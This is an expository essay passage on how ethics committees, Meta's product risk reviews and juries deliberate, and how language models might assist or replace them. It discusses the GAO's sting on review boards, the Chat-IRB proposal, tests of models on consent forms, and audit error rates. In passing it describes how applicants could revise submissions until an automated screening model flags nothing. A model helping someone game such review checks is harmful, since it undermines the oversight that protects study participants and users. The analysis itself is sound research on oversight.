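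These differences may have affected which hospitals contributed data. Committees had waived consent at 82% of the hospitals that took part and 47% of those that didn't. Refusals to waive consent may have kept some hospitals out, though hospitals with strict committees may have had other reasons not to join. National laws differ, so some committees may have had no choice about whether to waive it.

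In 2008 and early 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three commercial boards with a study that none should have approved. It invented a medical device company and sent the boards the company's research plan. The fictitious device, meant to help women heal after surgery, matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in the Food and Drug Administration's guidance. The investigators also forged a CV and a medical licence for a researcher who didn't exist.

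Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, told a congressional subcommittee that one board unanimously approved a device study after asking for minor edits, including a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though a quick search of the agency's online database would have called that claim into question. The board also never asked to see the animal tests that the application mentioned.

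The second board did ask for the animal results. The third wanted the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and asked about the timing and location of the tests. The investigators withdrew from both boards because they lacked the expertise to invent convincing answers. A member of the third board later called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

Coast IRB, a board in Colorado, approved the study. It protested that it was the victim of fraud, and according to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials it had at least asked for proof that the researcher held a licence, which the investigators then forged. But the investigators had modelled their device on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, so the board could have found evidence of a problem. Within weeks Coast announced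 that it would close, Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* reported.

Three boards are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the GAO had picked boards with relatively light paperwork. Kutz points out that a phone call or a site visit would have exposed the investigators, but all three boards communicated only by email or fax, and none questioned the CV or the licence. The two boards that stopped the study did so by reading closely and asking for what was missing. A current language model with web access could probably do both, and check the FDA's database as well.

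Language models can also help dishonest companies deceive review boards. The investigators gave up because faking the missing documents would have taken too much time and expertise, and a company could now get much of that expertise from a model. Boards that rely only on documents have therefore lost some of their protection, whether the reviewers are people or software.

A company may also be able to try several boards. Suppose that each has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous study, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five will approve it is

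$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

A committee's majority can overrule one careless member, but separate boards can't overrule each other, and a company that applies to several may need only one approval to start its study. If all five boards relied on the same model and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a mistaken approval would stay at 10% however many boards the company tried. That would be an improvement, unless the company could run the model itself and revise its application until the model flagged no problems.

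### When disagreement is an error

Whether the FDA had cleared the device was a matter of fact, and Coast got it wrong. Disagreements about consent are harder to judge. In *Chat-IRB?*, Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues (2025) point out that an acceptable level of risk or a proper consent process may depend on the participants' culture, education and economic circumstances. The same payment may barely cover the bus fare in one place and be hard to refuse in another. They add that biomedical risks, such as a drug's known side effects, are often measurable, while the risk that a study will damage someone's reputation is more subjective.

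They also count an institution's resources and tolerance for risk as local factors, but these are weaker reasons for treating participants differently. A hospital that fears lawsuits may demand a longer consent form without making anyone safer. Precedent can also be a weak reason. If two boards serve similar people and disagree only because one of them argued about phone calls years ago, local conditions don't justify the difference.

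One way to tell error from local judgement would be to show each board the other's reasons. If a board changes its mind after seeing a question it hadn't considered, it had missed something. If it still disagrees and can point to something about its participants or its country's law, the difference is probably legitimate. *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent* explains that boards seldom get the chance to compare reasons because they document their decisions poorly and often can't or won't share them. American rules also now send most federally funded studies with several sites to a single board, which removes the inconsistency but also the second opinions that would reveal a mistake.

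### The Chat-IRB proposal

Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose giving each committee its own language model. Developers would fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on specialised material. They would train it first on regulations and research ethics literature, then on the institution's policies, past decisions, letters to researchers and minutes. The system could also search these documents while writing an answer. It would help at four points, with people making the difficult judgements and the final decision.

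The first is screening. When an application arrives, the model checks it for missing information and possible ethical problems, such as a consent form that omits something important. It also recommends whether the study should be exempt, get an expedited review or go to the full board. That recommendation may be the system's riskiest task. A board member may still notice a problem the model missed in an application that goes to the full board, but if the model wrongly recommends an exemption and the staff agree, the committee never discusses the study. Sorting "routine" cancer patients out of tumour board meetings carries the same risk.

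Researchers could use the screening tool on their own drafts before submitting them. This would probably improve many honest applications, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues blame poor applications for some of the delays in ethics review. But a dishonest applicant could also use the tool to practice getting a misleading application past it.

Next, the model writes a preliminary review in which it summarises the study, identifies relevant precedents and guidelines, and tentatively assesses the risks and benefits. Boards often don't mention how the risks compare with the benefits, so a page about this in every member's papers could be a real improvement. But the review could also influence members like WCG's forceful first speaker, since they would all read the same opinion before hearing anyone else's. An ethics committee could decide before reading the model's report, as the tumour board in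 Mainz did, or ask the model for risks, benefits and open questions without a verdict.

The third use is consistency checking. The model compares the committee's proposed decision with its past decisions and policies, and flags any departure so that members can explain it or reconsider. It can also look for contradictions between the plan the funder approved, the plan the committee received and the description in the consent form.

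Comparing documents in this way might have helped in a case that Kutz describes. In 2002, a 47-year-old man died in a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug after 22 days of fever and other serious symptoms. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the board had not made sure that participants knew about them. A model given the label and the consent form could have found the omission. It could not have detected that the lead researcher kept leaving a man with no American medical licence in charge of the trial, unless somebody had reported it.

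Finally, members could question the model during the meeting, and it would search for precedents, guidelines and research, then write a report with references. This might help the quieter members most. A lay member could ask what a procedure involves without relying on the most confident scientist in the room.

*Chat-IRB?* is a proposal that calls for pilot studies. In November 2025, Seah, one of its authors, said that boards were not yet using generative AI to support their reviews, although some were becoming more open to it. Seah expected commercial boards to use it first because they have the means to build such systems quickly (Kusterbeck, 2025, *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*).

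### Tests on consent documents and case studies

The tests so far mostly involve the easier parts of ethics review. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* compared three systems on the information sheets that six clinical trials planned to give participants. Each system answered 32 standard questions about whether a sheet met the requirements of Britain's Health Research Authority. Two reviewers then graded the answers without knowing which system had written them.

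| | Average time | Answers rated "very good" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 minutes | 77.6% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.6 minutes | 56.7% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 23.3 minutes | 45.2% |

Claude was also the most accurate, found more departures from the guidance and made up the least. These are 2024 models, so the ranking is out of date and current models would probably do better. The gap between them still matters to a committee choosing a product, because two systems that both write fluent reports can differ a lot in how many problems they find. The test compared models with one another on a task that resembles proofreading, so it can't show how any of them would compare with a committee, or whether they would flag a trial that had an excellent information sheet but was too dangerous to run.

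Other researchers have used case studies. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* describes a test in which three AI platforms reviewed ten cases and effectively identified violations of good clinical practice, conflicts of interest and vulnerable participants. Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an earlier test in which four models each found several ethical issues in seven cases but also missed important ones. Case studies for teaching or testing tend to include their problems in the text, but the problem in a real application may be a missing page, as with the GAO's animal tests.

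Lidz and colleagues' method would make a better test because it would measure both the committee and the model against a list made by independent experts, rather than measuring the model against the committee. The experts would read real applications and list the criteria each one did not address. Researchers would then count how many of these the committee raised in its meeting and how many the model raised from the same documents. They could add a few applications with planted faults, including forged credentials.

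### Whether a model would inherit blind spots

Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on past decisions could reproduce the errors in them. If a committee has rarely reviewed studies of a certain group, for example, the model may learn to overlook that group's concerns. They propose testing the data for bias, auditing the system regularly and asking a range of people for feedback.

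In the recordings from the ten medical centres, the board needed to discuss risk and benefit in 91 reviews and did so in 39. As with the tumour boards, a model that perfectly imitated these boards would repeat their errors and score 100% for agreement. A better model that raised the subject in all 91 reviews would agree with the boards in only 43% of them.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues would validate their system partly by comparing its output with earlier human decisions. After deployment, they would retrain it on the differences between its first output and the committee's final decision. Some of those differences would be the model's mistakes, which retraining should correct. But if the committee ignored a valid point about risk, retraining could cause the model to omit that point in later reviews.

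The audit is also partly circular, because members read the model's report before they decide. If they come to rely on it more, their decisions will move closer to its recommendations. The audit would then show better agreement even if nobody was reviewing the studies more carefully.

Another difficulty is that the records can obscure disagreement. Stark found that a board's documents portray it as a single actor that evaluated a study, although its members had often started the meeting in disagreement. A model trained on minutes and decision letters would learn the outcome but little about the objections that nearly prevailed. Those objections may be the most useful part of the deliberation, since the same points could be decisive in later cases.

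The model does not have to inherit the blind spots. A general language model can already describe the seven criteria, and a committee can instruct it to address each one for every application. The training material would also include regulations and outside literature that contradict a committee's bad habits. The danger comes mainly from treating past decisions as correct answers. Using them as a searchable library is much safer, because a member can read an old decision and reject it.

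Consistency checking is an intermediate case. The system prompts the committee to explain itself when it departs from precedent, but not when it repeats an old mistake. This makes bad precedents slightly harder to abandon. Human boards also follow precedent, but their members retire, and new members ask why the board does things this way. A committee could partly replicate that questioning by periodically having the model review precedents without telling it what the committee had decided.

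### Offices with little deliberation to lose

Supporters of automation can reply that many committees do little careful deliberation as it is. Seah told Kusterbeck that some American ethics offices are "quite literally, an office of one". Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report that found some boards spent only one or two minutes on each review. The report is old, but Porsdam Mann and colleagues still describe offices with too little money and staff for the work. An imperfect model that reads every page could easily improve on a two-minute review.

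This is a strong argument for using models to find missing documents, contradictions and neglected criteria, but a weaker one for letting them decide which studies people should examine. Overloaded offices would benefit most from a model's recommendations, but they also have the least time to check them. Seah also notes that doctors can use their medical training to question an AI system's advice, while many committee members have no formal training in ethics. These members may find it hard to explain what is wrong with a fluent but mistaken assessment.

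Relying on someone else to check is already a problem in ethics review, and a model would give researchers and boards something else to rely on. Thomas Harter, who chairs a board in the American Midwest, told Kusterbeck that researchers count on the board to catch errors while the board counts on the researchers to make sure the science is sound.

An institution could use the time a model saves to discuss difficult studies better, as Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope, or to cut staff or review more applications. Critics cited in *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) worry that commercial boards will put efficiency ahead of thoroughness. Coast advertised the speed of its reviews, so this commercial pressure existed before the technology. Outsiders would also find it hard to see what had changed. Between 2015 and 2017, the four largest commercial boards in the United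 States all refused to take part in a study of how such boards work. If boards like these automate first, researchers will have no record of their earlier meetings to compare with the new system.

### Committees that advise on single patients

Hospitals also have ethics committees that advise on the care of individual patients, such as when a family wants to continue life support and the doctors think it is futile. Their advice is usually not binding, and members often talk to the family and staff before giving it. Schneiderman, Gilmer and colleagues (2003) tested these consultations in a randomised trial with 551 intensive care patients at seven American hospitals. Offering a consultation didn't change the death rate. Among patients who died in hospital, those in the consultation group spent about three fewer days there and 1.7 fewer days on a ventilator. The consultations apparently helped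 people stop treatment sooner when it wouldn't save the patient, though the trial couldn't separate the effect of the advice from that of the conversations.

A model could provide evidence about what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention proposals to train models on a patient's own data to predict that person's preferences. Such a prediction might help a family that is unsure what to do. If the relatives disagree or distrust the doctors, somebody would still have to talk to them, and they might not accept the prediction.

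## Meta's automation of its product risk reviews

Automated ethics review was still mostly a proposal in late 2025. By then Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was already automating reviews that groups of its staff used to carry out. Before the company launched a new feature, teams of reviewers asked whether it could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread misleading or toxic content. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that software would soon handle up to 90% of these assessments. (Meta is also moving content moderation to language models, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026), but individual reviewers did that work, not groups.)

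### The review that regulators required

The privacy part of the review has a legal basis. In 2012, Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled charges brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The FTC alleged that the company had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly let others see it. Facebook agreed to run a privacy programme, but the FTC later accused it of breaking the agreement. FTC (2019) announced a second settlement, which included a $5 billion penalty.

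Under the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020), Meta must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and record the decision. For riskier changes, such as products for minors or ones that use health data, it must also write a report that includes any safeguards it knew about but didn't adopt, with the reason for each. The order doesn't require that humans do the review or that reviewers meet. It does require a committee of independent directors, who meet an outside assessor every quarter, partly without managers present, but they oversee the programme as a whole and don't have to examine each product.

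Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* describes how the company chose to comply. Privacy experts from different parts of the company evaluated each project and decided whether it needed changes before launch, so a product team had to satisfy people whose main job wasn't to launch the product. If people disagreed about the risks or the remedies, they had to take the dispute to senior managers and ultimately to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

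Meta reviewed about 1,400 products, features and data practices a month in this way. Since the order covers every modification, many of these must have been small changes that gave reviewers little to debate. Meta says it had already automated part of this older process by drawing on past reviews of similar projects.

### How well the human review worked

No outside researcher has published recordings of these reviews, as Lidz and colleagues did for ethics committees. The nearest equivalent is a report by Protiviti, the consulting firm that Meta chose as its assessor with the FTC's approval. It covered the first six months of the redesigned programme, to April 2021, and found the foundations in place but also "gaps and weaknesses" that required substantial additional work.

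In May 2023, the FTC's *Order to Show Cause* cited these gaps as a substantial risk to the public and proposed to stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained. Meta (2024) replied that it had dealt with all of the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's design. The public versions of these documents black out nearly everything about the product reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers were overlooking risks or just keeping poor records.

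The FTC describes two failures in detail, both of which began before the 2020 redesign. Facebook had promised that children using its Messenger Kids app could talk only to contacts their parents had approved, but coding errors let unapproved people into some group chats and video calls. Facebook had also promised to cut off an app's access to a user's data if the user hadn't used the app for 90 days. According to the FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause*, some apps kept receiving data for about two years, until an engineer noticed the mistake in the code.

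In both cases the promise was reasonable, but the software did not work as promised. A group would probably have approved the plan, so automated checks on the code would have been more useful than a longer meeting. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system for keeping privacy requirements in force as data moves between the company's systems. Such a system can enforce a requirement once it has been set, but someone still has to notice that a new product needs one.

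Meta's staff have also approved bad plans. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, by Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) of the privacy group EPIC, describes an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the chief ethicist. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also cite reporting that Zuckerberg largely ignored staff who objected to giving minors access to chatbots designed for romantic role-play. The policy may not have gone through the product risk review, but its approval suggests that involving several departments doesn't guarantee that someone will object to a harmful plan, and any objection still needs someone with authority to act on it.

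### From debate to questionnaire

Meta had planned to automate more of the programme from early on. In the letter that accompanied the first assessment, Facebook (2021) promised to make more use of the company's strengths in automation and analytics. The large change came in the spring of 2025. Allyn and Bond obtained a slide that describes the new procedure:

1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
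2. In most cases it receives an "instant decision", which identifies areas of risk and the requirements for dealing with them.
3. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements, then launches.

People still review some projects, for instance when a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it. Meta's European headquarters in Ireland kept control of decisions about products and data in the European Union.

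Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company doesn't evaluate them mainly on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta says privacy is a core part of engineers' performance evaluations. Both accounts can be true if launching quickly counts for more in those evaluations.

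Krieger didn't oppose all automation, and neither did Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade. Harbath thought automated flagging could reduce duplicated work, as long as people checked the system.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk division. Michel Protti, the compliance chief for Meta's products, told staff in a memo that the company didn't "need as many roles in some areas as we once did", according to GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce*. He credited automation with more accurate and reliable results. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* cites sources who told the New York Times that at least 100 people were losing their jobs or changing roles. According to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, the affected teams seem to have been those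 responsible for complying with the FTC settlement.

Meta kept most of the more than 3,000 people it had working mainly on privacy. But the company had presented automation as a way to free experts for difficult cases, and it used some of the time saved to reduce staff instead.

The fullest official account, Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), describes a broader programme that covers safety and security as well as privacy and conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. The system fills in forms in advance, lists the relevant legal requirements, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still working on a product. Experts check its work and concentrate on the most novel and serious cases. Protti claims Meta now identifies risks earlier and applies safeguards more consistently.

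Earlier detection is a plausible benefit. When a committee reviews a finished product, fixing a problem may mean rebuilding the product, and reviewers will be under pressure to approve it. Greater consistency is also plausible, since software can apply the same rule to every project, but it will do so even when the rule is wrong. Protti gives no figures for either benefit.

### Whether the tool decides

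According to CPO Magazine, Rob Sherman, a deputy chief privacy officer at Meta, wrote in June 2025 that the automated tool only flagged the legal and policy requirements that applied to a product and was not involved in decisions about risk. His statement is hard to reconcile with the promise of an "instant decision" on a slide. It also conflicts with Meta's reply to NPR, in which the company said it audits the automated system's decisions on projects that people don't assess.

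Protti wrote in 2026 that in most cases AI does "a first pass" while experts are "double checking for accuracy". He doesn't say whether an expert looks at every case before launch or only at a sample afterwards. He also describes the goal as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default", so a full check of every case seems unlikely.

The accounts may differ partly over what counts as a decision. Suppose the tool lists three requirements, the team meets them, and the product launches. Sherman could say that the tool only listed requirements. But if nobody considered whether a fourth was needed, the tool's list determined that three were enough.

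It is unclear how much of the system is AI. Radical Compliance notes that the published parts of the October memo mention only automation, not AI. A fixed set of rules would be easier to audit than a language model, but worse at recognising an unusual risk in a team's description.

### Risks the team doesn't describe

The product team is the main source of information about its own project. It can conceal a problem, but more often it probably doesn't know there is one.

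One of the Messenger Kids errors shows how this could happen. In November 2018, a fault let Messenger users add people to video calls with children, including people the parents had not approved. If the team behind that feature had filled in a questionnaire, they might have thought of it as a convenience for adults and truthfully answered that it collected no new data and wasn't aimed at children. They might not have known what another team had promised parents. A reviewer who had worked on Messenger Kids could have asked what would happen when one of the callers was a child.

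This is a hidden profile, because the danger is visible only when someone combines what two teams know. In Li and colleagues' experiments, language models usually reasoned well once they had all the facts, and they failed mainly because nobody had raised some of those facts. An automated review based on a questionnaire can fail in the same way if the person who knows the missing fact no longer takes part.

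A system that can read the code and the promises Meta has made about its other products may find the connection more reliably than a group that happens to include the right reviewer. The scanning that Protti describes could do some of this. Filling in the form automatically helps less if the system copies from the team's own documents, since those will have the same omissions. Meta hasn't published what the system reads or whether teams get follow-up questions.

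Teams also learn from instant decisions how to fill in the form. A team that sees one of its responses add a month of work may describe its next feature more narrowly, without writing anything false. A human reviewer can also be misled, but can ask a question the team didn't expect.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also argue that AI can only repeat patterns, so it will copy Meta's past standards for approval and can't identify new risks. The claim about new risks is too strong, since a language model can suggest ways of misusing a feature that appear in no previous review. But copying past standards is a real concern, as it was for ethics committees, because Meta has described automating reviews by drawing on its earlier ones.

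### Sorting as the real decision

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But internal documents showed that it was considering automation in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Both can be true, because a small change to a teenager's account may be harmless. Someone still has to decide which changes are harmless, which is what reviewers used to argue about. If a harmful change passes as harmless, the people who might have objected never see it, as with mistakes in screening ethics applications.

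Suppose that 70 of 1,400 monthly launches have a serious problem. Suppose also that the system sends 10% of all launches to people for review, including 80% of those with a serious problem.

| | Sent to people | Cleared automatically |
|---|---|---|
| All launches | 140 | 1,260 |
| Launches with a serious problem | 56 | 14 |

Whether this is worse than the old process depends on how good the reviewers are. If they caught 70% of serious problems when they reviewed everything, they missed 21 a month. If they still catch 70% of those they see, they miss 17 of the 56, and the 14 they never see bring the total to 31. But if having fewer cases allows them to catch 90%, they miss only about six, and the total falls to 20. Automation could therefore make products safer even though some dangerous ones bypass the reviewers, but only if the company gives reviewers more time for each case instead of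 cutting their number in proportion to the caseload.

Audits can find some of the cases that the system wrongly cleared. If Meta audited 5% of the 1,260, it would expect to find fewer than one of the 14 in a month. Over a year it would expect to find about eight such cases, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. That assumes the auditors investigate the product. If they only reread the questionnaire, they will miss whatever the team left out.

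### No published error rates

Meta hasn't published the share of serious risks that either process missed, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real numbers. Outsiders got another reason to want those numbers in October 2026, when a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over false public statements about its data privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The published summary of the ruling doesn't mention the risk reviews.

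Meta could measure the errors with fairly little effort. It could give a random sample of automatically cleared projects to reviewers who had not seen the system's answer and could question the product team. It also has a "privacy red team", which tries to get around the company's safeguards. That team could submit projects with known dangers and incomplete descriptions, some to the system and some to human reviewers, and count how many of the dangers each caught.

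Outside oversight has produced little public evidence so far. The copy of the first assessment that reporters obtained was so heavily redacted that even the number of documents Protiviti had reviewed was missing (MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*). Meta also disputes the FTC's powers. In November 2026, its lawyer argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over the privacy settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government had told the FTC to review existing orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation (Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*).

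A settlement over teenagers' safety may reveal more. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay 51 US states and territories up to $17.1 billion and to accept independent audits with publicly reported findings, according to Protiviti's *Beyond Meta* (2026). The audits will cover Meta's commitments on Facebook and Instagram, so they could expose harmful features that passed a risk review, but they may not explain how the review missed the harm.

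The FTC's assessor is better placed to examine the review itself. Each assessment under the 2020 order covers two years, and the period ending in April 2027 is the first to fall almost entirely after the switch to automation. The assessor then has 60 days to finish the report, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish it.

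## Juries, and language models in the juror's role

Jurors deliberate in private, as Meta's reviewers do, but researchers know much more about them, having staged mock trials, questioned jurors after real trials and, in Arizona, filmed the jury room. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine et al., 2001) dates systematic research from 1953, when a University of Chicago team began a large study of juries.

A jury also has a different task from a tumour board. Its members are laypeople who all hear the same evidence, so a juror rarely knows a fact about the case that the others don't. Jurors differ in what they remember, whom they believe and what they have learned from experience.

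### What discussion adds to the first vote

For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the Chicago team asked jurors from criminal trials how their first vote had split, then compared the answers with the verdicts. The side that began with a majority lost about one case in ten. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to the fluid that develops a photograph, which brings out a picture already on the film. If they were right, a secret ballot straight after the trial would nearly always produce the same verdict as deliberation.

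Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005), in *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, point out a flaw in this comparison. Juries often argue before they vote, so the first ballot already reflects part of the discussion. Experimenters can avoid the problem by asking mock jurors for their verdicts before they deliberate. Majorities still tend to win in these experiments, but a majority for conviction wins reliably only if it includes at least three-quarters of the jury. If half the jurors favour acquittal at the start, the jury will probably acquit.

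*A Jury of One* describes the same asymmetry, in which jurors arguing for acquittal persuade their colleagues more easily than those arguing for conviction. This makes sense, since arguing for acquittal only requires raising a reasonable doubt. A simple majority vote doesn't favor either side in this way, so a jury that starts seven to five for conviction would convict on a show of hands but might not after deliberating.

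Discussion seems to matter more when there are more than two options. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), in *Inside the Jury*, showed 69 mock juries a murder trial with four possible verdicts. Thirteen juries did not return the verdict that most members had first preferred. Nine of them chose a different verdict, and four couldn't agree on one.

### Errors of fact and errors of law

A changed verdict may be better or worse than the original. Ellsworth (1989), in *Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?*, looked instead at which mistakes discussion corrected. She showed 216 adults in California a shortened version of the same trial, divided them into 18 juries and recorded their first hour of deliberation. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar. He said the victim had come at him with a razor, but the coroner had found the razor folded in the victim's back pocket.

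The juries handled the facts well. They returned to the razor several times, considered whether a passer-by could have put it in the pocket, and usually decided against it. After an hour, no jury was still wrong about an important fact. Jurors then correctly answered an average of 8.8 out of 14 multiple-choice questions about the facts, compared with the 3.5 expected from guessing. They also did better than people who had watched the trial without deliberating.

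Discussion did not similarly improve jurors' understanding of the law. Jurors averaged 11.7 out of 18 on true-or-false questions about the judge's instructions, and the 72 people who hadn't deliberated did just as well. Ellsworth calls the jurors' score no better than guessing, which seems too harsh, since guessing would average 9. About half of the jurors' 1,240 statements about the law were correct, and a fifth were clearly wrong. When a jury changed its mind on a legal point, it went from wrong to right 52% of the time and from right to wrong 48% of the time.

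Ellsworth found that the most forceful speaker usually won these arguments. On two juries, members who had voted "not guilty" switched to manslaughter because someone persuaded them that self-defence was the same as involuntary manslaughter, which the judge had told them wasn't relevant to the case. In a real trial, this mistake could send someone to prison.

The difference resembles the one between the baguette puzzle and a factual estimate. A juror who remembers where the coroner found the razor can remind the others, and they will recognise the testimony. But no juror can prove to the others that a definition of second-degree murder is correct, particularly if the jury has no written copy of the instructions.

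A language model could probably help jurors without having a vote, by explaining the instructions in plain English and answering questions during deliberation. Two of Ellsworth's juries asked for help, which the experimenters withheld. When she informally surveyed 15 local judges, most said they would respond to such a request by rereading the instruction aloud. A model could probably do better, but a slightly slanted explanation of "reasonable doubt" could also change verdicts, so the judge and both lawyers would have to see everything it told the jury.

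### A mixed jury

A jury's makeup can affect how well its members handle the facts. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, studied mock juries in the trial of a Black defendant. The study used 29 six-person juries, 14 all white and 15 racially mixed, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006).

The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information. Black jurors contributed to this, but white jurors also cited more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on a mixed jury. The final verdicts were similar, so the experiment is evidence that mixed juries discuss a case more carefully, but not that they reach more accurate verdicts.

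White jurors may have prepared more carefully because they expected to explain themselves to people with different experiences. A panel of models with assigned racial identities might not reproduce this extra care. In the simulated tumour boards, assigning GPT-5 a specialty changed its wording much more than its decisions.

### Whether everyone must agree

Under a unanimity rule, the majority has to deal with anyone who disagrees. In 1972, the US Supreme Court considered whether states could drop the rule in criminal trials, and the justices argued, with little evidence on either side, about how jurors would behave without it. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, saw no reason to think that jurors would refuse to listen to a colleague whose vote they didn't need. The dissenters expected "polite and academic conversation" in place of serious argument.

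In Hastie, Penrod and Pennington's experiment, some juries had to be unanimous and others needed only ten or eight votes out of twelve. Juries that didn't need unanimity tended to vote within the first ten minutes and to keep voting until enough jurors agreed. Juries that needed unanimity usually put off voting and discussed the evidence more thoroughly.

Diamond and colleagues studied 50 civil juries that the Arizona Supreme Court let researchers film between 1998 and 2001. Each jury had eight members and needed six votes for a verdict. Thirty-three juries were unanimous, 16 outvoted at least one member, and one reached no verdict. Most argued seriously, and some kept trying to persuade a holdout whose vote they didn't need. But in one case the foreperson asked whether a juror who disagreed had to stay. After learning that he did, the foreperson told him, "no offense, but we are going to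 ignore you".

The researchers found no sign that the holdouts were eccentric. The holdouts spoke as much as other jurors, had similar backgrounds, and didn't rely on misremembered facts. In one case, the majority decided that a landowner wasn't liable for a hazard because he hadn't believed it was dangerous. The holdout correctly said that the landowner's belief didn't matter under the judge's instructions. The discussion stopped once the majority had enough votes. Under a unanimity rule, the jury might have asked the judge about this.

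While the juries deliberated, each judge recorded how they would have decided the case. The judges agreed with the jury in eight of the split cases and with the holdouts in six, with one two-plaintiff case counted in both totals. They agreed with about 80% of the unanimous verdicts. Judges can be wrong too, but the holdouts evidently had arguments that a trained listener might accept.

Jurors also rated their deliberations from 1 to 7.

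| | Outvoted jurors | Majority on split juries | Unanimous juries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own influence | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Others' open-mindedness | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly the jury considered everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Losing could explain the first column, but not why the winners on split juries also rated the discussion lower than members of unanimous juries did. The three groups rated their cases as about equally close, so easier cases probably don't explain the difference. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington assigned the voting rule at random and found the same pattern, so the rule itself probably matters.

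The main drawback of requiring unanimity is an occasional hung jury, one that can't reach a verdict. About 6.2% of criminal juries hang in large American cities. Only 42% of hung juries have one or two holdouts, so accepting ten votes out of twelve would lower the rate to about 3.6%. Diamond and colleagues think the better discussion is worth the additional hung juries. They also expect the majority would have prevailed anyway in most of the cases they studied, so unanimity probably improves the process more often than it changes the result.

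The Supreme Court reversed its position in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020) and required unanimity to convict anyone of a serious crime. It relied on the historical meaning of a jury trial, not on studies of how juries behave. Povilonis notes in *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (2026), however, that not every state requires unanimity to acquit. Alabama still allows death sentences without a unanimous jury, and Friedman reports in *Restoring Unanimity* that 80% of the people on its death row were sentenced that way.

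### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Dissenters may help a group even when they persuade nobody. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth studied how a minority affects the thinking of people who disagree with it. In a 1987 experiment with Julianne Kwan, participants saw strings of letters that contained one word read forwards and another read backwards. Some heard that most people in their group had first noticed the backward word, and others heard that only one person had. All participants then searched new strings for as many words as they could find.

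Participants who had heard about a majority copied its method, reading backwards more and forwards less. Those who had heard about a minority read in both directions, rearranged the letters, and found more words overall. The minority had made them consider more than one way to read, rather than converting them to reading backwards.

Appointing a dissenter may help a committee less than having a sincere one. In 2001, Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which everyone knew that one member was playing devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions, even when the devil's advocate in the other groups believed the assigned position. In a related experiment, people who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for the view they already held.

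The content of the argument can't explain these differences, so they probably come from how the group interprets the argument. A sincere dissenter risks annoying everyone, which suggests they have a strong reason for speaking up, and the others may wonder what it is. They can dismiss a devil's advocate as someone doing a job. After hearing one, they may also feel they have considered the other side and can stop thinking about it.

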